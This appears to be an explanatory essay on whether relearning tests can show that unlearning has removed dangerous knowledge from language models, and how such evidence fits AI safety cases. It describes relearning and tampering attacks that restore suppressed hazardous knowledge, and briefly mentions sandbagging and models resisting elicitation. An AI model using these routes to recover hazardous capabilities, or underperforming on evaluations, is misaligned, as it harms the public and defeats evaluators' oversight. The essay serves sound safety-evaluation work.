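# Relearning tests as evidence in AI safety cases that dangerous knowledge has been removed

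## Unlearning, relearning and safety cases

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses specified knowledge, or a specified capability, while keeping the rest. Interest in it grew out of privacy law, which gave people a claim to have their data removed from systems trained on it. AI safety researchers want to use it to remove dangerous knowledge, such as what large language models learn about pathogens, malware and toxic chemicals when trained on much of the public internet. A developer who could remove that knowledge would have a strong reason to call the model safe, since no prompt can extract what a model does not contain.

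A model can stop showing knowledge without losing it. Researchers have repeatedly found that unlearned models recover their old answers after a little further training, an effect they call relearning. Relearning tests therefore matter to anyone judging a safety case that rests on the claim that dangerous knowledge is gone. A safety case is the document in which a developer argues that a system is safe enough to use.

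### How knowledge gets into the weights

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. Training starts with random weights. The training software runs a passage through the model, measures how badly the model predicted each next word (the loss), and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. Repeating this over an enormous amount of text makes the model good at prediction, which requires it to learn facts. For example, a model cannot reliably complete "the capital of Mongolia is" unless something in its weights links Mongolia to Ulaanbaatar.

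Nobody writes that link into a particular slot, but researchers have found some structure. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) concerns one type of layer, which computes

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is a list of numbers representing the text so far, K and V are tables of weights, and f is a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Each row of K is a key that gives a high number when the text matches some pattern. Each key has a corresponding row in V, and the layer adds up the rows whose keys gave high numbers. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reviews later work that located individual facts in such layers and edited them.

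*Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, cautions that these key-value memories mix memorised content with general patterns, and that it is still unsettled where a network stores what it has memorised. A developer therefore can't simply locate a dangerous fact and erase it, or inspect the weights afterwards to confirm that it is gone.

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a much smaller set of data. It usually changes the weights only slightly, but that can be enough to transform what the model says while leaving most of what it originally learned in place. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical account in which small changes to the weights near the output can severely degrade a model's answers and leave its internal features almost intact. Most unlearning methods are a kind of fine-tuning, so they too may change a model's answers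 without removing the knowledge behind them.

### What unlearning aims at, and how

The forget set is the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set is the data on which performance must be preserved. In the simplest case, which Xu and colleagues formalize, the forget set is a known part of the training data and the retain set is the rest. Ideal unlearning would then produce a model statistically indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Retraining a large model is far too expensive to do routinely, so most studies use low scores on the forget set and unchanged scores on the retain set as proxies.

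Forget and retain sets are less exact for dangerous knowledge, because nobody has a list of every document from which a model learned about viruses. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses biology papers from PubMed and a filtered crawl of GitHub documents as forget sets, and Wikitext, a general-knowledge corpus, as the retain set. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also pairs the benchmark's hazardous documents with Wikitext. Such a forget set is a sample of a subject, and the unlearning method has to generalise to the rest.

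Li and colleagues used Wikitext as their retain set. They had also collected retain sets of biology and computing text, closer in subject to the forget sets, but found that their method worked better without them. Text too close to the forget set risked teaching the model the unlearned material again. Using Wikitext made the unlearning less precise, and the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

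The oldest family of methods reverses ordinary training. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, which ordinary training would lower, so the model gets worse at predicting those passages. On its own, this also damages everything else the model has learned, so developers usually add a second term that rewards good performance on the retain set, with a number λ to set the balance between the two. Variants replace the true next words with random ones, or use negative preference optimisation, a gentler penalty for assigning high probability to the forget set.

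RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, works on the middle of the model instead. Li and colleagues introduced it together with their benchmark. For each token (a word or piece of a word), every layer of a model produces a list of numbers called activations, which the later layers use to work out an answer. RMU picks one layer and draws a random direction u, which then stays fixed. Fine-tuning pushes the activations for forget-set text towards that direction, scaled up by a constant c, and holds the activations for retain-set text where they were in the original model. Averaged over tokens, the loss is

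L = ‖h_new(forget) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h_new(retain) − h_old(retain)‖²

where h_old and h_new are the activations in the original and the changed model, and α sets the weight of the second term. Whenever the text concerns the forbidden subject, the later layers receive something loud and meaningless. The procedure updates only three layers, and Li and colleagues drew the awkward inference themselves: RMU may hide knowledge more than it unlearns it.

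With filtering, the developer removes dangerous documents from the data before training begins, so the model never trains on them, except for any the filter misses. Someone who has only downloaded a finished model can't use this method. Filtering also doesn't stop an attacker from supplying the removed documents later through fine-tuning.

In distillation, the developer first applies an unlearning method like those above to the original model, then trains a second model, with random starting weights, to imitate the first one's outputs. Because the second model does not reuse the first one's weights, it has, at least in principle, no way to learn the dangerous knowledge if that knowledge never appears in the outputs it is trained on. Distillation requires a substantial new training run.

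### WMDP and the meaning of 25%

To check whether unlearning has worked, researchers need a test of dangerous knowledge that is safe to publish. They usually use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote it at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The questions avoid the most dangerous material and cover its precursors, its components and closely related topics, on the assumption that a model that cannot answer them probably lacks the more dangerous knowledge too.

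To check the theory, Li and colleagues tested a model before and after unlearning on 122 biology questions that they had withheld from the benchmark as too sensitive to release. Both times, its scores were similar to those on the public questions. This is decent support for the proxy in biology, though it comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and one unlearning method. Li and colleagues also say that a low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high score does not prove that it could combine what it knows to do so.

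Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. RMU lowered the score of Yi-34B, an open model with 34 billion parameters, from 75.3% to 30.7% on the biology questions, while the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%. The model appeared to have lost its dangerous biology knowledge while keeping most of its other knowledge.

But consider what the score measures. The test software looks at the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and counts the highest as the answer. A model that never learned any virology has nothing to go on and lands near 25%. So does a model in which every fact survives but whose later layers can no longer make use of them. The first is removal: the knowledge is not in the weights, and an attacker gains nothing from the model's having once been trained on it. The second is suppression,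 where the knowledge is still in the weights and merely fails to show in ordinary outputs. The score cannot separate them, because both models choose letters equally badly. (A score well under 25% would be more informative, oddly enough, since a model needs some trace of the right answers to avoid them so consistently.)

Li and colleagues tested for hidden knowledge in two ways. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct answers from the unlearned model's activations, and it did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would make the model answer. The search succeeded against the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but the unlearned version was still producing gibberish after 2,500. These results are some evidence that the knowledge was removed, but the prompt search covered only two questions, and neither test changed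 the model's weights.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a level between suppressing a model's behaviour and true forgetting. At this level, unlearning has weakened the knowledge inside the model without eliminating it, so an attacker has to work harder but can still succeed. The survey places most gradient-based methods at the lowest level, where only behaviour is suppressed, and calls true forgetting in large language models an open challenge.

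### Relearning attacks

A relearning attack trains a model further to bring back what it has unlearned. Suppose a model has learned 100 facts about an invented island, such as the name of its harbour, the year its lighthouse burned down and the colour of the ferry. No fact can be worked out from the others. The model gets 95 of 100 questions right on a four-choice quiz about them. Its developer then applies an unlearning method to these facts, and the score falls to 25.

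Now a tester fine-tunes the model on ten of the facts and asks about the other ninety. If the model gets about 23 of those right, it is still guessing. If it gets 70 right, the fine-tuning must have restored access to knowledge that was still in the weights, because the ten training sentences did not contain those answers.

Real tests are rarely this tidy, but the effect is well documented. According to *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026), even a small amount of the forgotten data can quickly restore the unwanted knowledge, and Xu and colleagues report that brief fine-tuning on unrelated text can do it too. Their formal definition uses the original model's score (E₀), its score after unlearning (Eᵤ) and its score after relearning (Eᵣ). Forgetting is reversible if Eᵤ is far below Eᵣ and Eᵣ is close to E₀. It is irreversible if Eᵣ stays near Eᵤ. Irreversible forgetting counts as targeted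 erasure only if the model's other abilities have survived, since a model that has collapsed altogether will also fail to relearn.

The definition requires the relearning to be brief, use a small set of data and never go back to the full training corpus. Without some such limit, the test couldn't show whether knowledge had been removed, because enough training can teach almost any model almost anything. Even with the limit, part of Xu and colleagues' evidence is hard to interpret. In their single-request experiments, they fine-tuned on the whole forget set and then measured accuracy on the same set. One model's accuracy fell from 78.9% to 65.4% after unlearning and rose to 76.6% after relearning, but we can't tell from those figures alone how much of the rebound was old knowledge and how much was newly learned. The island test avoids this problem by using only questions about facts that were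 not in the relearning data.

### Safety cases and inability arguments

These distinctions matter in safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, with evidence behind each claim, that a particular system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. Its four parts are objectives, arguments, evidence, and the scope within which the argument holds. An objective can be quite specific. In the paper's example, a system is unacceptable if its chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more per year.

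Safety cases originated in energy, petrochemicals and transport. Companies in those industries used to approach safety by following design rules, but a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that a company could follow every rule without asking whether its plant was safe. With a safety case, reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the operator argues convincingly that it is safe. In some industries, including nuclear power, a regulator must accept the argument before granting a licence. The aviation, defence and self-driving car industries also adopted safety cases. Critics say that an inadequate case can look reassuring, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work.

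Safety cases reached frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, in 2024. That March, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the arguments a developer might use into four categories in *Safety Cases*. Governments and AI companies were also showing interest by the time Buhl and colleagues wrote later that year. The relevant category for unlearning is the inability argument, which holds that the system cannot do the harmful thing even if someone tries to make it. Clymer and colleagues compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument is like claiming that the robber is an infant. If the robber is a grown man in a cell, the developer needs a control argument, which relies on the cell to prevent the theft.

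A developer supports an inability claim with proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that a dangerous system ought to be able to do. One example from Clymer and colleagues is scoring above 50% on questions related to bioweapon development. By that measure, a model that RMU has brought down to 31% on WMDP appears incapable. But Clymer and colleagues also require that the system still fail after fine-tuning meant to make it succeed, and that the argument hold even if the weights are public. Li and colleagues did not claim that RMU meets this standard. They left fine-tuning after unlearning out of their threat model, reasoning that a company that keeps its weights private can always unlearn again just before serving the model, and they said that relearning in openly released models remained unsolved.

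A score near chance therefore doesn't establish inability, and a successful relearning run doesn't by itself disprove it, because an attacker with enough data could also teach the material to a model that had never seen it. A developer needs further evidence to claim that the knowledge was removed.

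## What a removal claim has to prove

A developer who says that a model has lost dangerous knowledge needs to state the claim so that a reviewer can test it. The full claim is that no attacker with access A and budget B can raise capability C above level L during period T. For example, C might be knowledge of dangerous viruses, measured by a quiz with four choices per question, and L might be a score of 35%. The claim might assume that the attacker has downloaded the weights (A) and has 1,000 GPU-hours of computing and 5,000 documents (B), and it might cover the two years after release (T). A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one of the chips used to train AI models.

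Without B, the claim would be false for any model, since enough training could teach it virology. The claim also needs T, because otherwise it would have to hold against hardware and attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### The claim as a tree

Safety engineers break a large claim into a tree of smaller claims until those at the bottom are specific enough for evidence to support directly. A removal claim divides into five parts.

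| Sub-claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The developer defined C well and measured it well | Expert judgement that the test questions track the real danger; scores on questions that the developer never saw; open-ended tasks as well as multiple choice |
| The model now lacks C | Low scores in ordinary use; no trace of C in tests that read or edit the weights; relearning no faster than in a model that never trained on the material |
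| C does not return within B | Relearning runs that spend the whole budget and still leave the model below L |
| The tests were strong enough | A record of every attack and the effort behind it; attacks by an independent team; proof that the same attacks work on a model known to be hiding C |
| Nothing after release changes the answer | Tests of compressed and further-trained versions; forecasts of attack costs; a stated condition that forces a new safety case |

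All five have to be true. If each independently had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 77%.

*TamperBench* (2026), a set of standard attacks on model safeguards, reports that developers often evaluate safety only on the original model, before anyone has altered it, which can make the safeguards look much stronger than they are. Running a relearning attack helps, but the attack may fail either because the knowledge is gone or because the attack was bad. Clymer and colleagues list several reasons fine-tuning can fail to bring out an ability that a model has. The examples may be too few or too alike, the training may go wrong, or the examples may demonstrate one way of doing a task when the model could have done it another way. They add that a sufficiently advanced model might deliberately resist the training.

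A developer can check whether an attack works by running it on a model that is known to have the knowledge, such as a copy of the original that has only been trained to refuse questions about viruses. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the unlearned model is very little evidence that the knowledge is gone. Trying many kinds of attack also helps. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous documents out of training data, cites several earlier works which argue that a model's resistance to many kinds of tampering would be convincing evidence that it lacks the mechanisms for the harmful behaviour.

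### Behaviour, cost and removal

Developers can make three claims about an unlearned model, and it's easy to slide from one to another.

A behaviour claim is that the model does not show C. Test scores and refusal rates support it, and it justifies predictions about how the model will respond to similar prompts. That may be enough when the weights stay on the developer's servers and other safeguards are in place. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), for instance, cites the model's high refusal rates on hazardous chemistry and biology benchmarks in explaining the decision to release it in the Meta AI assistant. Refusal rates are good evidence about what an ordinary user will see, but they can't rule out suppression.

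*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared models trained to refuse certain questions with models that had been through unlearning. The researchers fine-tuned both on sentences structured like the forgotten ones. The models trained to refuse recovered almost completely within a few steps. The unlearned models also recovered, but consistently less, so they were harder to restore. They may still have contained the knowledge.

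A cost claim is that recovering C takes at least X. It justifies exposing the model to attackers with resources below X, for as long as the figure stays true. The minimum is hard to prove. An attack that succeeds with 500 GPU-hours shows only that recovery takes no more than 500, since a better attack might need just 50. The developer has to infer the minimum from the testers' failed attempts to recover C with less, which is why the strength of the tests has its own branch in the tree.

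A developer who claims to have removed a capability is claiming that recovering it is no easier than teaching it to a model that never had it. Anthropic made a claim of this kind about GRAM, an experimental training method that puts what a model learns about a dangerous subject into a separate module that the developer can later delete. Anthropic trained a model on a mix of web text, code and scientific papers that included virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. It reports that deleting a module removed the matching capability about as effectively as never training on the data. When its researchers tried to restore the knowledge with a small amount of malicious data, this was about as hard as it was with a model trained on filtered data.

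Only this last claim matches the meaning of removal, because only it compares the attacker's position with what it would have been if the model had never been trained on the dangerous knowledge. Testing it therefore requires a model that never had that training. Measuring how hard the knowledge is to recover can't by itself show whether the claim is true, because some subjects are hard to teach to any model and others are easy.

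Suppose that the budget B is 1,000 GPU-hours, and that the best attack on an unlearned model takes 3,000 hours to restore C. A comparable model that never saw the material takes 30,000 hours to learn it. The unlearned model meets the budget, but it still saves the attacker 27,000 hours, so the developer has suppressed the knowledge without removing it. Now suppose that a different capability takes 600 hours to restore in the unlearned model and also 600 hours to teach to the comparable model. The developer really has removed it, and the safety case fails anyway, because the attacker can afford to put it back. (Whether that matters when the attacker could do the same with some other public model is a question about acceptable risk.)

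A safety case therefore has to show that recovering the knowledge would take an attacker substantial effort. Its argument tree also includes the removal claim, because removal makes this much easier to believe. If the knowledge is still in the weights, a single attack may bring it back with almost no effort. Once it is gone, every attacker has to supply it from outside, and the developer can estimate the effort required by teaching the knowledge to a model that never had it.

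No developer seems to have published a safety case or system card (a developer's document describing a model's tests and risks) that relies on unlearning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) lists thirteen works on safety cases for frontier AI, including sketches of cases about cyberattacks, scheming models and safeguards against misuse. None of them is about unlearning, although the paper calls the list illustrative.

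Even the evidence for a cost claim is rare. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models include no tampering tests. The paper identifies OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only known case in which a developer reported adversarially fine-tuning such a model before releasing it.

### Unlearning in a cyber inability argument

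*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed template for an argument of this kind. It shows how a developer could argue that an AI model lacks the ability to make cyberattacks much worse. It uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence, in which an argument connects a claim to the ones below it in one of two ways. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, and substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar that is easier to test. Each step carries a side-claim, for example that the parts cover everything.

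The template starts from the claim that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divides attacks into familiar and novel ones. For familiar attacks, the developer lists risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a person with technical skills but no security expertise uses the AI system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer concentrates on the easiest risk models, reasoning that a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

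Nobody can test that directly, so the developer substitutes capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice computer system to find a hidden string of text. The AI system counts as safe if it can't raise the non-expert's performance to that of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer must justify the exercises and the threshold, ideally by testing real people at both levels, and then report the AI system's results.

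Besides reporting low scores, the developer has to show that the testers did not under-elicit the system, which means failing to bring out abilities it has. The testers might have made too little effort, or the system might have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues want the testers' effort to match the attacker's sophistication. Light testing may be enough for an unsophisticated attacker, but for a sophisticated one, testers should use the best available prompts, tools and fine-tuning, and continue until more work brings little improvement. Goemans and colleagues count supervised fine-tuning, which trains the system on examples of the task done well, as evidence against both insufficient effort and sandbagging.

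Unlearning would enter this tree near the bottom. The score after unlearning goes where the template has the evaluation result. Relearning runs go under the claim that the testers did not under-elicit the system, since a relearning run is supervised fine-tuning on the forgotten subject. The safety case depends on that branch much more than usual. Testers of an ordinary model worry that they might have missed something, but testers of an unlearned model know that the developer deliberately trained it to score badly, and they have to show that this isn't all it learned.

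The template doesn't include a comparison with a model that never saw the material, and it doesn't need one to argue inability. If fine-tuning raises the system above the threshold, that argument fails whether the fine-tuning reactivated old knowledge or supplied new knowledge. A developer who wants to claim removal has to add the comparison as a separate branch.

Clymer and colleagues treat unlearning as a control argument, which depends on restrictions that the developer keeps in place. The developer erases dangerous facts by filtering or unlearning, then repeatedly fine-tunes the system on related questions to check whether it has relearned them. If it has, the developer resets its memory or erases the facts again. They rate this as weak to moderate evidence, partly because a system could cause harm through general skills such as persuasion, which don't depend on particular facts and might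 be impossible to remove without damaging its reasoning.

Control arguments require secure weights, so they don't apply once a developer publishes the weights. The developer also can't erase anything more from the copies already released. Unlearning can therefore support a safety case for a published model only as an inability argument.

### How the argument can fail

Goemans and colleagues use the word "defeater" for a reason the evidence might not support the claim. They recommend writing defeaters into the safety case, where reviewers can see them.

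The most obvious defeater for an unlearning claim is a stronger attack than the testers tried. Goemans and colleagues note that attackers may have better data than the testers, such as a state's secret collection of software flaws, and that better data can make fine-tuning more effective. They suggest setting the capability threshold low enough to allow for this. Attackers may also use a kind of attack that the testers never considered. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that research on tampering has mostly studied fine-tuning, although people can also edit a model's weights, remove parts of it or steer its internal activity. Unlearning can also fail without an attacker. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing methods fail when someone compresses the model to 4 bits per weight, which many people do just to run a model on cheaper hardware.

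A poor proxy for C can invalidate the argument even if every attack fails. Goemans and colleagues point out that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the system does badly on, and that scoring skills separately may miss what the system can do by combining them. If a developer tries ten unlearning methods and keeps the one that lowers the benchmark score most, some of the drop may be specific to that benchmark and not extend to the rest of the subject. Testing on questions that played no part in the choice partly addresses this. *Forgetting That Sticks* reports results only from multiple-choice tests and says that open-ended tasks need separate checks.

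The comparison model can also be flawed. If its training data included some of the dangerous documents, it will learn the subject quickly, and an unlearned model that relearns just as quickly will seem to have lost the knowledge. If the comparison model is worse at learning, the unlearned model will seem to retain knowledge even when it doesn't. The first flaw is more dangerous because it can lead a developer to release a model that should have stayed private.

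Finally, attacks get cheaper over time. If the cost of a given training run halved every year, a capability that cost eight times the attacker's budget today would be affordable in three years. Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and from software built around the model, and for gains from extra training that uses more than 10% of the original training compute. Once those allowances run out, the developer must write a new case. This is sensible for a model behind an interface, which the developer can withdraw if the new case fails. But copies of a released model stay in circulation, so the original case has to cover the whole period in which the capability would be dangerous. Goemans and colleagues accept that a case for an openly released system may need more foresight for this reason.

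Cheaper computing directly weakens a cost claim, but it doesn't by itself overturn a removal claim, because it helps an attacker just as much with a model that never had the knowledge. Success with a new method that works only on models with hidden knowledge would show that the removal claim had been false from the start.

### Arguing for safety after the fact

Feakins and colleagues come from safety assurance, the field from which AI researchers borrowed the safety case, and they think AI researchers left out much of it. They mainly object that AI developers build a model, test it, and then call it safe because they found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also test engines, for instance against bird strikes, but their case for an engine's safety rests on decisions made throughout its design. For Feakins and colleagues, a safety case starts with development and continues until the operator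 retires the system. They argue that if AI researchers adopt the name without the methods, the record of safety cases in other industries is no reason to use them for AI.

This criticism applies especially to unlearning, which repairs a finished model. Safety engineers try to eliminate a hazard first, and settle for reducing the risk only if they can't. A reviewer with that training would ask why the developer let the model learn from the dangerous documents at all. In 2025, Anthropic researchers noted that existing unlearning methods can fail to remove harmful information fully without damaging other abilities, so they filtered the information out of the data and trained new models from scratch. The results in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that filtering is useful but can be defeated in models with public weights, so the developer would still have to run relearning tests.

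The reviewer would also ask what happens later. *Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what AI systems can do, describes three layers of control: choosing the training data, changing the model through training (which includes unlearning), and restricting the finished system with filters and monitors. A safety case covering the system's whole life would address all three. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which presents an unlearning method designed to withstand relearning, warns against treating unlearning as a complete guarantee and recommends adding independent audits, access controls and monitoring. A developer who has published the model's weights can still commission audits, but cannot control access to the copies and can do little to monitor them.

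Feakins and colleagues make the narrower objection that the Goemans template places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument to connect them. An unlearning case could easily repeat the mistake by putting a graph of failed relearning attempts under the claim that the model lacks C. The developer has to explain why those failures imply that C is absent, and most of the difficulty is in that explanation.

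Advocates of AI safety cases had published partial answers to this critique before it appeared. Goemans and colleagues present their template as one part of a fuller case, say that decisions before deployment matter too, and require plans for revising the case and taking the system offline. Buhl and colleagues note that in some settings a developer writes the safety case before building the system and updates it throughout the system's life. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking and to revoke approval if the case no longer holds. An advocate could add that careful design can't replace a final test, because a filter may miss documents and an attacker benefits from whatever it misses.

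That last reply seems right, but it doesn't help a developer who paid no attention to design. Whoever builds the comparison model needs to know which documents the original model learned about viruses from. A developer who kept no usable record of the training data may be unable to test for removal at all.

### Greenblatt's objection

Feakins and colleagues also draw on Ryan Greenblatt, a critic from within AI safety. By their account, he holds that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they distort how people reason, and that developers should collect evidence instead. His essay, Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), is milder. It is about what AI companies should disclose, and proposes that they publish a risk report with the strongest evidence for and against danger, reviewed by outsiders with no stake in the company. Developers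 could still write a safety case, as long as the report included criticism of it.

He worries that researchers who set out to argue that a model is safe will start to think like advocates. He expects the problem to be worse because a company would probably not stop if it failed to make a good case. In unlearning research, a team that wants to show removal may stop attacking the model when the attacks fail, and keep adjusting it when they succeed. A risk report would list every relearning run, including the successful ones, and record who chose when to stop.

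The best reply, which Greenblatt states himself, is about the burden of proof. Evidence about powerful AI will be scarce, and companies can avoid looking for bad news. Scarce evidence counts against release if a model is presumed unsafe until its developer shows otherwise, but in favour of release if the public only asks whether a report contains compelling evidence of danger. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden, but he expects that emphasising safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and that pointing out their flaws would not be enough to trigger strong action.

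Clymer and colleagues propose a compromise in which an outside team writes a "risk case" against the system and reviewers read it alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the idea's originator meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Anthropic has begun publishing risk reports under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, and expects to issue one every three to six months.

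A safety case, whatever the document is called, requires the developer to show that the dangerous knowledge has been removed. A developer who has tried only two weak attacks can truthfully report no evidence that the knowledge is recoverable, but has not yet shown that it was removed.

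## Comparison with a model that never saw the material

Suppose 200 steps of fine-tuning raise an unlearned model's score on a virology quiz from 25% to 60%. Fine-tuning can also teach a capable model new facts, so interpreting this rise requires giving the same fine-tuning to a model that never trained on virology. If that model also reaches 60%, the original training gave the attacker no advantage. If it reaches only 30%, most of the recovery came from knowledge that the unlearning left in the weights.

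Papers call the comparison model the oracle or the retrained model. It is trained in the same way as the original model but without the forget set, so the developer has to decide exactly what that set includes. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, define the comparison model as one trained on the original data minus everything directly related to the unwanted capability. This definition is hard to apply to some subjects. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, point out that nobody can draw a clear line between general biology and the knowledge needed for a bioweapon.

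The result of a relearning test depends on what the comparison model's training data left out. A model trained without any biology would learn virology slowly, so the unlearned model would appear to have kept dangerous knowledge. If the data left out only a few dozen dangerous papers, the comparison model would learn virology quickly, and the unlearned model would appear to have lost that knowledge. A safety case should therefore list the material left out, and the list should match what the developer claims to have removed.

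### The ideal of indistinguishability

The starting weights and the order of the documents are random, so two training runs on the same data produce different models. The standard for unlearning should therefore be that it produces any given kind of model with almost the same probability as retraining does, not that the unlearned model is identical to a retrained one.

Research on certified unlearning makes this precise. Let A be the training procedure, D the full training data, F the forget set and U the unlearning procedure. In the form given by *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025), U achieves (ε, δ)-certified unlearning if, for every forget set F and every set S of possible models,

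Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D \ F) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. D \ F is the data without the forget set.

S can be any property of a model, such as reaching 60% on the virology quiz within 200 steps of relearning. Suppose that 1% of retrained models have this property. If ε and δ are both zero, exactly 1% of unlearned models have it too. If ε is 1, at most about 2.7% do, plus δ, which is a small allowance for rare events that break the stricter rule. The limit grows quickly with ε because it is proportional to e^ε. At ε = 5 it is 148%, which has no effect because a share can't exceed 100%.

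A guarantee with small ε and δ would be very useful in a safety case. It would cover every attack, including those not yet invented, because every attack starts from the weights, and the weights would be statistically almost the same as those of a model that never had the knowledge. The swapped inequality also means that a procedure can fail the definition even when its models resist an attack better than retrained models do. This would happen if 90% of retrained models relearned virology in 200 steps and no unlearned model did.

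### Why the guarantees don't reach language models

Most proofs of certified unlearning assume that the loss is convex, according to *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026). A convex loss is shaped like a single bowl, so training always ends in the same place, and we can prove where that place moves when some data are removed. A neural network's loss has many valleys, so training can end in different places.

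Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested what happens when a developer ignores the assumption. They trained and unlearned a small image classifier many times, each time randomly choosing which candidate images to train on and then unlearn, and which to leave out. They then used only the unlearned model to guess which images belonged to which group. More accurate guesses imply a larger ε. For one method with a proof that holds only for convex losses, they concluded that ε was at least 142.5, which makes e^ε a 62-digit number. This was worse than any result they measured for methods without a proof.

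Two methods whose proofs apply to neural networks passed the audit. Sarmasarkar and colleagues found ε bounds near zero for one of them even when they set its certificate to allow an ε of 100,000. A certificate that loose gives no useful guarantee, so either the method works far better than its proof implies or the audit missed something. The audit can only disprove an unlearning claim.

The noise these methods add damages the model's accuracy. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) examined noisy fine-tuning, which continues training on the retain set and adds random noise to every weight at each step until the noise masks the forget set's contribution. A small image classifier's accuracy fell from 88% to below 20%, and 300 more steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it. The combined noise grows with the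 square root of the number of weights, while the method caps the size of each useful update, which suggests that a model with billions of weights would do worse. Dolgova and Stich lost much less accuracy by adding noise to one block of weights at a time, but they tested this on small image classifiers as well.

Dolgova and Stich also explain why a worst-case guarantee can't take much less compute than retraining. Suppose that retraining takes more than 1,000 steps, but 1,000 steps of certified unlearning are guaranteed to produce a good model from any starting weights. Then 1,000 steps would also turn random weights into a good model, which contradicts the assumption that retraining takes longer. To avoid this contradiction, they assume that the original model and the retrained one lie within some distance of each other. The developer then has to estimate that distance without having trained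 the second model.

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a certificate of this kind for a large language model. Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*, prove a more practical but much weaker guarantee. Their theorem limits how far a classifier's output probabilities differ, on average, from those of the ideal retrained classifier, but it doesn't limit how much of the removed material the weights still contain. They say the theorem also applies to some language-model methods that correct the model's outputs.

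Even a full certificate would cover only a listed set of training documents, so it would not show that all dangerous knowledge had been removed. A model with a certificate for 5,000 virology papers could retain everything it had learned about viruses from other sources.

### Matching the outputs is not enough

If nobody can prove that the weights are the same, a developer might settle for showing that the unlearned model answers like one never trained on the material. A system can meet that standard while still containing everything it was supposed to forget. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, built such a system for privacy requests. The original model drafts each reply, and software discards the draft if the unlearned model assigns it a much lower probability than the original does. On a benchmark about invented authors, the system's forgetting scores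 came close to those of a retrained model. But the system still runs the original model, so anyone who obtained its weights would have that model too.

Lee and colleagues ran a cleaner version of this test, with a single model design and no filter. They first trained a 100-million-parameter reference model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean text, with Korean as the capability to be forgotten. They then trained an oracle with the same design on the English text alone. Because they built both models themselves, they knew the oracle had never trained on the Korean data.

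Next they trained two more models to imitate the oracle's output probabilities on English and Korean text. One was a copy of the reference model, so it began with Korean in its weights, while the other began with random weights. Both models' outputs became almost identical to the oracle's. By any test of ordinary behaviour, the converted reference model had unlearned Korean perfectly by copying the oracle, the model that unlearning methods try to approximate.

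Finally, they fine-tuned the oracle and both imitators on Korean text for 500 steps. They repeated this at several learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and compared the models at whichever rate worked best for the attacker. The converted reference model learned Korean quickly. The imitator with the random start learned it slowly, at close to the oracle's pace. The pattern was the same at every learning rate, and also when they replaced Korean with multiplication and division, and English with addition and subtraction.

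All three models behaved alike before the fine-tuning, so the difference must come from the weights. A toy example shows how that can happen. Let the answer to question i be a · kᵢ, where kᵢ is a number stored for that question and a is one weight that all the questions share. The right answer to each of the 100 questions is 10. In a suppressed model, a is 0 and every kᵢ is 10. In an empty model, a is 1 and every kᵢ is 0. Both models answer 0 to every question, so they can't be distinguished by their answers.

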